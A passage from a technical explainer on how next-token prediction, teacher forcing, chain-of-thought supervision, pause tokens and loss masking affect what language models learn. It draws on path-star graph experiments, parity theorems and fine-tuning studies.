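Teacher forcing makes this search unnecessary for every node except the first. When the model has to predict 88, the training program has already put 23 into the context, and only one link leads away from 23. The model can find 14 and 61 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

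A model that has learned only the shortcut looks quite good in training. If it divides its probability equally among the five arms, its loss is ln 5, or 1.61, on the first choice and nearly 0 on the other three nodes. The average loss over the four nodes is 0.40, a perplexity of 1.5, and the model predicts 80% of them correctly. But when it has to write the path itself, it reaches the goal only one time in five.

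Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs each and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. Two were transformers, and the third was Mamba, a different kind of network included to check whether the problem was specific to transformers. They also tried two changes to the training. One replaced the correct path's nodes in the context with identical dummy tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the question alone. The other reversed the target, so the model wrote the goal first and worked back to the start. The table shows how often each model found the right path on graphs with five arms.

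| Model | Ordinary training | Path hidden from the context | Path written in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Mini, trained from scratch | 19.1% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Large, already pretrained | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| Mamba, trained from scratch | 20.2% | 0% | 99.1% |

With ordinary training, accuracy also stayed close to chance for two and ten arms. To confirm that the models were using the shortcut, the researchers gave them a random first node and let them continue. With five arms, the models followed that node's arm at least 99.5% of the time, even though it usually led away from the goal.

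*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) tracks the same failure during training. The model soon learned to predict every node except the first. Its accuracy on that node then rose for the training graphs, which it was memorizing, but stayed at chance for new ones.

The shortcut hinders learning because it removes useful training signal. Predicting the later nodes could have taught the model parts of the backward search, but once it can predict them by simple lookup, the model learns nothing more from them. To test whether these easy tokens were instead distracting the model from the hard one, Bachmann and Nagarajan removed the rest of the path, so that the model had to predict only the first node. GPT-2 Large still got just 18.9% right with five arms. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also reports that the first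 node is hard to learn in isolation.

The first node alone provides a weak training signal because the model gets credit only when the whole search is right. Suppose a model could try ten different operations at each step of a four-step search. It would have 10,000 possible combinations, and one with three correct operations would earn no more credit than one with none. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) makes a related argument that once a model has perfected the shortcut, learning the right path is at least as hard as learning parity, the odd-or-even problem that Tang and Lu's fine-tuned model failed to learn.

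*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how long a search models can discover when they train only on the first node. A small transformer trained from scratch handled arms of up to three nodes. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, reached seven with examples in its prompt. These figures are generous because they count any result reliably above chance as a success.

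The models could carry out longer searches than they could learn directly. After training on arms of five nodes, the best ones succeeded on arms of up to eight, while models trained directly on six, seven or eight nodes never did better than guessing. Mixing short and long searches in the training data also helps. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers trained this way learned to look at least 15 steps ahead.

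In a final experiment, Xu and colleagues added the backward search to the training text as a chain of thought. The models then solved arms of twenty nodes, the longest they tried, after only 20 training updates. This supports the complaint that published text omits too much, because the models had struggled when the text left the derivation out. But it also counts against blaming token-by-token scoring, which works very well for learning written derivations.

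### Changing what the model has to predict

Writing the path in reverse works because the model can then find each node from the previous one with a single lookup. This is easy to arrange when the right order is known, but Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that no one knows how to do the same for a text like a story.

Multi-token prediction is a more general method, in which extra output layers at each position predict tokens beyond the next one. In the example, the model would have to predict 88 and 14 at the start node, before the context reveals 23. The 14 is the easiest to find because it is directly linked to the goal. Once the model can find 14, it can use it to find 88, and then 23. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) finds this kind of backward reasoning in a theoretical analysis, where the model first attends to the goal and then follows the links that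 lead to it. Hiding the whole path from the context is an extreme version of the same idea. It taught GPT-2 Large to solve the puzzle with five or ten arms, but failed with twenty arms and with much longer paths.

Multi-token prediction doesn't always help, though. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that models with four prediction heads failed on a five-arm graph. The only model to solve it perfectly had instead learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens.

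The gains can also be small. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) compares methods on Blocksworld, a planning problem about moving blocks. Predicting two tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 45.6% to 51.3% with the least training data, but only from 77.9% to 79.3% with the most. A more elaborate version reached 85.7%.

Thankaraj and colleagues edited the training data and left the network and the loss almost unchanged. In half of the examples, they copied a later part of the path and inserted it near the beginning between two special markers. An edited example might give 7, then the markers enclosing 88 and 14, and then the full path from 23 onwards. They excluded the opening marker from the loss so that the model would not learn to produce it at arbitrary points, but they scored every inserted node. A Llama model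 with 1 billion parameters went from 20% to 100% on the five-arm puzzle and from 5% to 100% with twenty arms, even when it wrote the path directly without first stating a goal. On longer paths with two arms, it stayed near 50% when it wrote the path directly but reached 91% when it first wrote its own intermediate goal.

They also found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could solve the five-arm puzzle after ordinary next-token training, but still failed with twenty arms. So the original failure isn't a fixed limit on what such training can teach.

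Frydenlund (2025) goes further in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* and disputes that the puzzle reveals a basic flaw in next-token prediction. Frydenlund made the puzzle learnable for small transformers by randomly hiding or replacing some of the correct nodes in the context. If the context hides 23 but the model still has to predict 88, it must work backwards from 61 through 14, which is most of the search that leads to 23. Predicting the later nodes therefore trains the model on parts of the hard step again.

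The order of the links also mattered, because each position can read only earlier positions. When Frydenlund kept each arm's links in sequence but still mixed the arms together, the models could learn the puzzle with no other change. Frydenlund argues that training doesn't have to prevent the shortcut, as long as it lets the model learn the search in parts. These experiments used at most five arms and 15 nodes per path, and the methods worked less well as the graphs grew. The results refute the claim that ordinary training can't teach the task, but they don't show that ordinary training is a reliable way to teach planning.

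### Errors that accumulate

After training, a model has to continue from its own text, errors included. Researchers call this mismatch with teacher forcing exposure bias. The usual way to show the danger is to multiply probabilities. Suppose a model predicts each token with 99% accuracy and has to write 142 tokens. The chance that it gets every one right is:

0.99¹⁴² ≈ 0.24

So a model that seems excellent would produce a fully correct sequence only about 24% of the time. In general, a model with an error rate of ε per token has a (1 − ε)ᴸ chance of getting all L tokens right.

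This calculation assumes that every token has the same 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, but real errors tend to cluster in difficult passages. A hundred responses of 142 tokens contain 14,200 tokens, of which 142 are wrong at 99% accuracy. Those errors could all fall in ten hard responses, leaving the other 90 entirely correct, or they could be spread so that every response contains at least one. Average accuracy per token is therefore a poor measure of how many whole responses are right.

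On the path-finding puzzle, by contrast, the formula's prediction is too high. The model averages 80% accuracy over four nodes, so the formula predicts that 41% of paths will be correct. The real figure is 20% because all the errors occur at the first choice. To check whether errors also accumulated later, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the model the correct first node. It completed the rest almost perfectly, even on paths of length 40. They stress that accumulated errors and unlearned steps need different remedies. Software that checks the output and backtracks can help a model that makes occasional slips, but not one that never learned how to choose the right arm.

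The formula also counts a result as failed if it departs from the expected text at any point. But many departures are harmless, like writing "so" where the original has a comma, and a model can correct others. If it corrected nine errors in ten, the effective error rate would fall to 0.1%, and the chance of a good result over 142 tokens would rise to about 87%. Critics say teacher forcing fails to teach models to recover from errors in this way.

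The critics are right that teacher forcing gives a model no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Web pages contain mistakes that people later correct, but the model would not necessarily make the same ones. In scheduled sampling, developers replace some of the context with the model's own predictions. Frydenlund simplified this method by using random nodes instead. Reinforcement learning provides this practice more directly, because a rollout that recovers from an error can still earn the full reward. The complaint therefore applies to pretraining and ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but not to all of a current reasoning model's training.

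### The narrower claim that survives

Even if later losses can train earlier computation, the losses on 88, 14 and 61 can't teach the model to search before it writes 23 once it has learned the shortcut. The gradient from a token shrinks as the token's probability approaches 1, so when the model gives 88 a probability of 0.999, the gradient from that token is only about a thousandth of its maximum size. The sine task had no such shortcut, so the later losses stayed large until the network learned to prepare.

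The argument holds only for particular steps. Next-token training can fail to teach a step if the reason for it appears only later in the text, or not at all, and the correct preceding text makes the later tokens easy to predict without having learned the step. This failure is likely when finding the step takes a long, unwritten search that earns no credit until every part is right.

Scoring every token is not the cause. The models that learned to write the path in reverse were scored on every node, and multi-token prediction adds more scores at each position. GPT-2 Large guessed as before when only the first node was scored.

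No one knows how often ordinary text creates these conditions. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that novels do, because an author may plan a plot twist before writing the scenes that lead up to it, but they did not test this. Thankaraj and colleagues came closer to a test by training a model on simple children's stories with future sentences inserted. When they specified a goal for the story, GPT-4, used as a judge, chose their model's version over one from an ordinarily trained model prompted with examples 76.5% of the time. It chose their model's version only 40% of the time when both models wrote freely.

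## Why reasoning may need token-by-token supervision

The path-finding puzzle became easy once the training text spelled out the backward search. Theorists have proved a similar result for a very wide range of problems. Some functions that are practically unlearnable from questions and answers alone become easy for a network to learn when the per-token loss also covers correct intermediate steps.

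### Parity with and without the steps

The standard example is parity, the odd-or-even problem on strings of bits. The string 10110 contains three ones, so with 1 for odd and 0 for even, an answer-only training example reads:

10110 → 1

A worked example gives the running parity after each bit:

10110 → 1 1 0 1 1

The first token of the working copies the first bit. Each later token depends on only two earlier tokens, the previous running parity and the next bit. The later token is 0 if those two match and 1 if they differ. A network that learns this rule can compute the parity of the whole string.

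A network trained only on answers has to discover which bits matter. A 50-bit string has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, sets of positions whose parity could be the answer. A rule that uses 49 of the 50 relevant positions is no better than guessing, because the missing bit changes the answer half the time. A method that improves the network by small adjustments therefore gets almost no information about which adjustments help.

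The answers do contain enough information to work out which positions count. Each example is an equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and slightly more than 50 of them are usually enough. Abbe and Sandon (2020) point out in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that other algorithms can learn parity exactly, while gradient descent with a little noise can't in a reasonable number of steps. The difficulty also depends on the network. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) observe in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that any proof that one fixed function is hard to learn has to be about a particular algorithm and model, since someone could always build the function into the learner.

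### What the theorems assume and prove

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) studies the task of computing the parity of an unknown half of the bits in a string. Its worked examples give the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of pairs of pairs, up to the answer. The paper proves that a very wide recurrent network, a simple kind that reads one token at a time, can learn this task with teacher forcing in a number of updates that grows only as a power of the string length. Without the intermediate results, the error rate stays near 50% unless the number of updates grows exponentially. This negative result applies only to gradient descent that uses the exact average over all inputs. The version that developers use in practice works on random samples and can learn parity from a specially constructed starting network.

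Teacher forcing does little harm here. Wies and colleagues show that when the network continues from its own output, its chance of getting the final answer wrong is at most the sum of its error rates at the individual steps.

They also tested transformers the size of BERT-base, an early language model. On 32-bit strings, a transformer trained only on answers learned nothing in more than two million steps, but one also trained on the intermediate results learned the task easily.

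Their main theorem extends beyond parity to any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. A network can learn such a function if the training examples list the output of every gate in a circuit that computes it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned by any polynomial-time algorithm from inputs and answers alone. Good ciphers rely on this, since an attacker without the key should be unable to predict the next output even after seeing many inputs and outputs.

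*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) shows that the network can be even simpler. Each token can come from a linear predictor, which compares weighted sums of the preceding tokens. A linear predictor can't compute even the parity of two bits in one step. But for every function that a computer can evaluate efficiently, there is a set of training sequences, with the intermediate steps written out, from which linear predictors learn to approximate it. Malach also trained a network without attention on fully written-out multiplications of two four-digit numbers. It got 96.9% of new products exactly right, compared with a reported 5.3% for GPT-4.

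The size of each reasoning step also affects how hard the task is to learn. A predictor that can take the parity of k bits at once needs only about n/k steps for an n-bit string, but with gradient methods, the training needed to learn each step grows exponentially with k. Using fewer, larger steps therefore saves tokens but can bring back the difficulty that the steps were meant to remove.

Malach's theory allows a different predictor at every position, so the number of examples grows with the length of the working. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, instead reuse a single rule at every step, as a language model does. They measure the flexibility of a class of rules by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For a class of VC dimension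 V and working of T tokens, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as follows:

- from answers alone, up to V × T
- from complete working, at most V × log T

A worked solution contains T examples of the same rule in use, while an answer shows only the combined result of T uses. Later theorists tightened both bounds. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved that with complete working, the number of examples doesn't have to grow with T. With answers alone, it can grow at essentially any rate from constant to proportional to T, depending on the class of rules. In November 2026, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the best possible number of examples for two-token vocabularies with a simple method that trains several predictors on random resamples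 of the data and combines their predictions for each token by vote.

Joshi and colleagues consider computing time perhaps the bigger advantage. One of their examples is a rule that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the most recent bits passes a threshold. If the working is visible, every token gives an inequality that the weights must satisfy, and standard software can solve these in polynomial time. No polynomial-time method can learn the rule from the answers alone, assuming that TC⁰ circuits are hard to learn, which follows from, among other things, the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption.

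All these positive results require complete and correct working for every training example. Web text rarely provides that.

### A few worked examples among many bare answers

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this requirement. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training examples gave the running parity, and the rest gave only the answer. After about ten million examples of ordinary next-token training, the model was still right only half the time. The researchers then switched to GRPO with a reward for the final bit alone. Accuracy quickly rose to 100%, and the typical answer grew from 1 token to 50.

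The model had learned to write out the working before reinforcement learning began. When the researchers sampled from its probabilities, it wrote the running parity about 25% of the time, as in the training data, and those answers were correct. The other 75% were guesses, half of them right, so overall accuracy was 62.5%. The score of 50% came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

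Two choices explain why greedy decoding failed. The first is the opening token. A worked answer always starts by copying the first bit of the string, and a bare answer matches that bit half the time, so the copied bit has a probability of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 and greedy decoding selects it. The second is whether to continue. Only worked answers continue past this bit, and they account for 0.25 of the 0.625, so continuing has a probability of 0.4 and stopping 0.6. The model therefore stops and gives the first bit of the string as its answer.

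If p is the share of worked examples, continuing is the most likely option when p is greater than (1 − p)/2, or above one third. The threshold in experiments with 25 bits was close to this. When 75% of the examples were worked, the model quickly learned to solve the task through next-token training, without reinforcement learning.

The effect of the reward is easiest to see in STaR, another method the researchers tried. STaR samples answers, discards the wrong ones and fine-tunes the model on the rest. In the first round it keeps all of the worked answers (25% of the total) and half of the bare ones (37.5%). Worked answers now make up 25/62.5, or 40%, of the new training data. That is above the threshold, so greedy decoding switches to writing out the steps. In general, the odds of a worked answer double each round:

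new share = 2p / (1 + p)

The share starts at 1% and passes one third after six rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this result for linear predictors, using a reward that checks the whole working. The total training needed stays manageable unless worked examples become exponentially rare as the strings get longer.

In this experiment, the per-token loss taught the model to carry out the steps, and the outcome reward taught it to write them down. Reinforcement learning could fail if it began too early. In multiplication, too, it depended on what the model had already learned. With five-digit numbers and 25% worked examples, reinforcement learning rapidly raised accuracy from near zero. With seven-digit numbers and only 10% worked examples, the model never learned from those examples, so reinforcement learning had no existing ability to amplify.

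The researchers also fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, keeping the working in only 5% of the examples. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model fine-tuned on complete working. Reinforcement learning then closed the gap with few samples, after which the model kept improving and produced solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning data. Tsilivis and colleagues think the model was probably drawing on its pretraining, which the parity theory doesn't cover.

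### Right answers from wrong working

Checking the final bit was enough for the parity model because its long answers were already correct. The same check helps much less when a model still has to find the right steps. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case using parity over a secret set of positions.

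Suppose the correct answer is the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3 in an eight-bit string, but the model uses bits 1, 2 and 5. Its answer is still right whenever bits 3 and 5 match, so an outcome check accepts this wrong method on half of all strings.

Even averaged over many rollouts, the reward only slightly favours the right method. Suppose the model reads positions from left to right, correctly starts with bit 1 and picks the other two at random. Only one of the 21 possible pairs is right, so the chance of a reward is 1/21 + (20/21 × 1/2), or 52.4%, compared with 50% after a wrong start. Each extra secret position divides this difference by roughly the string length, and the number of samples needed to detect a difference grows as the inverse square of its size.

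Bu and colleagues consider two curricula that make the early tasks easier. The first asks for the value of a single secret bit, then for the parity of two, then of three. At the first stage, the right position earns a reward every time and a wrong one only half the time, so the difference is easy to detect. The second curriculum supplies most of the correct working as a hint and shortens the hint at each stage. For strings of d bits with k secret positions, either curriculum needs about (k + 1) × d² samples, ignoring slowly growing factors, while direct training needs at least about d²ᵏ⁺². In an experiment with eight bits and three secret positions, both curricula converged after 76 samples and direct training after about 1.6 million.

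The analysis assumes that the model can already combine two bits correctly and only has to learn which position to read next. It also assumes a plain gradient method that can't solve the examples as a set of equations. Both curricula use only outcome rewards, but setting them up requires knowing the partial answers or the start of the correct working. They therefore reintroduce some supervision of the steps, though it is less demanding than providing a target for every token.

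### How far the theory reaches

The hardness results also apply to reinforcement learning from scratch. A learner that starts with no useful knowledge and gets a reward only for the right answer has no more information than the question and answer provide, so under the same cryptographic assumptions it can't learn all efficiently computable functions in polynomial time.

A large pretrained model, by contrast, has already been trained on text that includes many worked solutions, and an outcome reward can build on the steps it learned from them. The theorems don't establish how many such solutions a model needs, how complete they must be, or how well steps learned on one kind of problem carry over to another. Malach explicitly excludes from the theory the prompting of models trained on large amounts of text.

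The hardness results also concern worst cases and growing inputs. In Tsilivis and colleagues' experiments, next-token training eventually solved parity for strings of 11 and 12 bits, even when worked examples were scarce. The positive results need a loss on the tokens that carry the steps, but parity sequences contain no filler, so these results don't show that every token in ordinary written reasoning needs a loss.

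Evidence from pretrained models is more mixed. *MathShikkha* (Ali and Hossain, 2026) fine-tuned four models with 4 to 7 billion parameters on 1,030 mathematics problems in Bangla. One version of each model was trained on only the final answers, and the other on solutions written by GPT-5.4. Both versions used the same problems, prompt loss mask and scoring. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems from the same dataset and on a separate set of school-textbook problems.

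| Model | Same dataset: answers only | Same dataset: worked | Textbook: before fine-tuning | Textbook: answers only | Textbook: worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.5% | 47.4% | 68.8% | 46.5% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.1% | 44.0% | 58.6% | 37.7% | 65.8% |
| Mathstral-7B | 48.8% | 43.6% | 25.7% | 26.2% | 49.8% |
| GanitLLM-4B | 29.6% | 48.1% | 67.2% | 45.1% | 72.1% |

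On the same dataset, training on worked solutions significantly helped only GanitLLM. When the researchers repeated the Qwen comparison with a different random seed, answer-only training was 11 points better. On the textbook problems, training on worked solutions was 20 to 28 points better for every model. For Qwen and DeepSeek, the gap widened as problems required more steps. Qwen's accuracy fell from 56.6% on one-step problems to 16.7% on four-step problems with answer-only training, and from 72.4% to 58.3% with worked solutions, although there were only 12 four-step problems.

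Training on worked solutions improved the model's accuracy. But in a sample balanced between right and wrong answers, human annotators found its reasoning steps no more valid than before any fine-tuning. In 15.4% of the cases, the model had reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, which is roughly what one would expect from Bu and colleagues' analysis.

The textbook results favor supervised steps, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of scoring the steps from the benefit of writing them out before answering. At test time, the models trained on worked solutions wrote about 380 tokens per problem on the original dataset, while the answer-only models wrote between 7 and 26. Three of the four models lost about 20 points on the textbook problems after answer-only training, which suggests that this training stopped them from using reasoning they already had.

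## Leaving some tokens out of the loss

The parity results don't show whether a model also benefits from a loss on tokens that contain no reasoning step. The simplest test is to keep the usual per-token loss but mask it at some positions. The clearest case is a token with no content.

### Pauses that carry no loss

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think Before You Speak*, added a pause token to a model's vocabulary, with its own learned vector. During pretraining they inserted copies of it at random places in the text, amounting to 10% of each sequence. The training program skips the loss wherever the next token is a pause. Suppose two pauses fall between "3 × 4 =" and 12:

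| Last token the model has read | Next token | Does the loss count? |
|---|---|---|
| = | first pause | No |
| first pause | second pause | No |
| second pause | 12 | Yes |

The model predicts 12 from its vector at the second pause, which it computes using the vectors at the first pause and all earlier tokens. The gradient from the loss on 12 therefore flows into the computation at both pauses and into the pause token's learned vector. This trains the model to use pauses when they appear in the text, but it doesn't train the model to write them.

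In fine-tuning, Goyal and colleagues appended 10 or 50 pause tokens to each question and scored only the answer. When the model answers a new question, the software appends the pause tokens again and ignores the model's predictions until the model has processed the last pause token.

They tried this on models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 200 billion tokens of web text and fine-tuned on nine tasks. With pauses in both stages, the larger model beat the same-sized model trained without pauses on eight tasks. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, and 8 points on CommonSenseQA. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, its score rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. The pause model was pretrained on about 10% less real text, but it also did more computation for each answer.

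The model needed pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning to get the full benefit. When Goyal and colleagues added them only in fine-tuning, about five tasks improved, but by smaller amounts, and performance on GSM8K got worse. When they added them only in pretraining, just two tasks clearly improved. So most of the benefit came from computation at the pauses while the model was answering, and the model had to learn early on how to use it. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary pretraining biases a model towards quick computation. Adding more pauses didn't always help. On GSM8K, ten worked best, and the gain disappeared with fifty.

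Pauses also can't do what written working does, because they add parallel calculations but no extra sequential steps, like the filler numbers in the GPT-6 Astra tests. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) show that if a transformer rounds its internal numbers to a fixed number of digits, a polynomial number of pauses strictly enlarges the set of problems it can solve. If the precision can grow with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer with pauses can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. A model that answers immediately is also limited to TC⁰, so pauses help it reach that limit but not pass it. In their experiments, two-layer transformers struggled to learn parity until given pauses.

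Repeating a single pause token may not be the best use of the extra positions. In 2025, *Enhancing Latent Computation in Transformers with Latent Tokens* compared 16 pauses with a more elaborate set of learned tokens that had the same number of parameters. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.8% on GSM8K with the pauses and 55.3% with the other tokens. Continuous thoughts feed the model's own vectors back in as input, which does add rounds of computation.

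### Filler in models that never trained with it

Goyal and colleagues also appended 10 or 50 full stops to the questions of an ordinary model and found no gain. Many newer models benefit from such filler without special training, as GPT-6 Astra did on competition mathematics.

*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains from filler tokens of up to 12.4 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly in smaller models. The choice of filler mattered a lot. Using more than 64 copies of the padding token, which software normally uses to fill out short sequences, severely reduced the performance of three of the four models.

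*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested whether models could recall two numerical facts and add them. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and fifty counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as one would expect, since the model has not yet processed the question at that point.

The benefit of filler still varies widely from task to task. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Every kind of filler helped the model count variables, but none helped on an arithmetic task where it scored almost zero. On multiplication, where it scored 90.6% without filler, Fibonacci numbers added 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours cut accuracy to nearly zero. Even where filler helped, ordinary written reasoning did better.

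It isn't clear why filler works now when it failed in 2023. Larger models might have more spare capacity, but the evidence is mixed. Goyal and colleagues saw gains on more tasks with their larger model than with their smaller one, but in the 2025 tests, the smaller models gained most.

### Pauses that change what a position learns

A masked pause may help even if the extra computation doesn't matter, because it changes which losses reach the token before it. In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this effect by inserting pauses between reasoning steps.

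Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to predict the first word of the next step from its vector at the full stop that ends the current step. If a masked pause follows the full stop, the full stop's position has no target of its own, and gradients reach it only from later positions that attend to it. This is roughly the reverse of Wu and colleagues' myopic training, which kept the immediate target and blocked gradients from later positions.

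Kim and colleagues fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on worked math solutions. Adding masked pauses at step boundaries improved the average score across five benchmarks by 1.7 to 6.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning. They then tried placing the same number of pauses elsewhere, using the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Fine-tuning method | Mathematics | Code |
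|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 51.4% | 65.2% |
| Masked pauses between question and response | 50.5% | 66.6% |
| Masked pauses at random places | 49.7% | 65.3% |
| Masked pauses before tokens the model finds unlikely | 46.4% | 66.9% |
| Masked pauses at step boundaries | 53.9% | 67.7% |
| Scored pauses at step boundaries | 51.3% | 64.9% |

The last two rows differ only in the mask, and scoring the pauses eliminated the gain. But the mathematics result depends heavily on AMC23, one of the five benchmarks, which has only 40 problems. Masking the pauses raised the AMC23 score by 10 points, or four problems, which accounts for 2.0 of the 2.6 points between the two rows. The code results are better evidence for the mask, because it raised scores by 2 to 4 points on all four benchmarks.

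Kim and colleagues offer two explanations for why masking helps. One is that masking lets the model use the full stop to summarize the step. They fine-tuned a small model on synthetic arithmetic, then trained a simple classifier to read the step's answer from the vector at the full stop. It succeeded 28.2% of the time with masked pauses, 27.0% with scored pauses and 13.3% without pauses. Since masked and scored pauses gave similar results, better summaries can't be the main reason that masking helps.

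The other explanation is that masked pauses reduce forgetting. In a separate experiment, a small transformer learned one set of number sequences and then another. It learned the second set equally well with or without pauses, but its loss on the first set rose to about 6 without pauses and only 1.5 with them.

### Reasoning that stays in context unscored

Forgetting is a practical problem for developers who fine-tune a reasoning model on their own data. These models write their chain of thought in a marked block before the answer, but most fine-tuning data doesn't include one. The developer can leave the block out or insert an empty one, but either way, training with an ordinary loss teaches the model to go straight to the answer.

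Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, measured how quickly this happens. They fine-tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions. The training responses contained a short explanation and an answer but no separate reasoning block. At regular intervals, they checked how often each model still wrote a complete, non-empty reasoning block.

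On chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped doing so entirely while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement. Llama-R1-8B also fell to 0% when the data omitted the block, but stayed at 71% when the data included an empty one. The fourth model, Olmo-3-7B, ended near 60%, mostly because it left its reasoning unfinished.

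The damage spread to other subjects. After training with empty blocks, Qwen3-8B reasoned on only 60% of GSM8K problems, and its accuracy fell to 80%. It was right 98% of the time when it did reason. These figures imply that it was right on only about 53% of the rest:

(0.80 − 0.60 × 0.98) / 0.40 ≈ 0.53

The model could still reason well but often didn't start.

A loss mask removes much of the pressure to skip the reasoning. Twist and colleagues kept the empty block in the context but excluded it from the loss, either alone or with the prompt. Under both masks, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B kept reasoning on nearly all mathematics and code problems and on far more of the chemistry questions than without a mask. However, Qwen's chemistry accuracy peaked at 44–47%, lower than without the mask. Llama-R1-8B ended with complete reasoning on 62% of chemistry questions when only the block was masked and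 on 54% when the prompt was masked too, but its accuracy on GSM8K dropped.

They also filled the blocks with reasoning written by GPT-5-mini and scored it. This restored Llama's reasoning almost completely and brought Qwen's rate to 55% on chemistry. But Olmo completed its reasoning on only 22% of GSM8K problems, compared with 69% when the empty block was masked. These rates measure only whether reasoning is present, not whether it is correct or affects the answer.

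Instead of using an empty block, Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, kept the model's real reasoning in the context for it to read and scored only what came after the reasoning. The model had to decide whether an assistant should speak up or stay silent at a given moment in a group conversation. Speaking is right only about 13% of the time, so they measured performance with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the two choices equally.

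Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.536 with reasoning and 0.096 without it, because without reasoning it spoke up almost every time. Training on decisions with no reasoning text raised the score without reasoning to 0.620 but lowered the score with reasoning to 0.367. Masked training avoided this drop, and the model still wrote out its reasoning in about 99% of cases, but it did no better than the untrained model.

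Mendi and Bent trace this to their choice of examples. To avoid explanations made up to fit a known answer, they used only reasoning that the model had written itself and that had led to the right decision, so the training data contained nothing about the cases it got wrong. The mask also contributes to the problem. By the end of the reasoning, the model usually gives its decision a probability near 1, so the loss on that one token has almost no gradient. Because the reasoning has a weight of 0, the loss doesn't directly make good reasoning more likely or bad reasoning less likely. Masked training can change how a model uses its reasoning, but it is a poor way to teach a model to reason better.

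Leaving tokens out of the loss is more useful when the working contains a mistake that the model should detect but not copy. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) built examples with a wrong first solution, a critique and a correction. In the running example, the wrong solution might be "3 × 4 = 11, 11 + 5 = 16". They masked the wrong solution and scored the critique and the correction. This trains the model to recover from errors, which ordinary teacher forcing doesn't do, without training it to make them.

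Removing this mask for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lowered accuracy on every benchmark. But fine-tuning on these examples lowered the model's average accuracy from 34.1% to 26.5%, and it rose to 39.8% only after reinforcement learning.

The mask can also cover the answer instead of the reasoning. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) had models answer first and then justify the answer, and trained them with a loss on the justification alone. After this training, the models' immediate answers were more accurate in 91% of the combinations of model and benchmark.

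The justification comes after the answer, so the model can't use it to answer. The loss on the justification may still improve answers by changing the computation at the question, which the model also uses to answer. But telling open models to answer and then justify helped in 83% of cases, even without this training. On one set of school competition problems, the instruction raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.1% to 11.6%. Sin and colleagues think the instruction itself changes how a model approaches the question. Training did better than the instruction alone in 73% of cases.

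### Choosing which ordinary words to score

Masking can also apply to pretraining text, where no one has marked which tokens matter. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) first tracked the loss on individual tokens while a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. The loss fell noticeably on 26% of the tokens. It stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11%, and rose on 12%.

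They concluded that much of the training was wasted, and built a model called Rho-1 that skips many tokens. They first trained a reference model on a small collection of high-quality text. For each token in the larger collection, they then calculated

excess loss = current model's loss − reference model's loss

and scored only the tokens with the highest excess, 60% of them for the 1-billion-parameter model and 70% for one with 7 billion.

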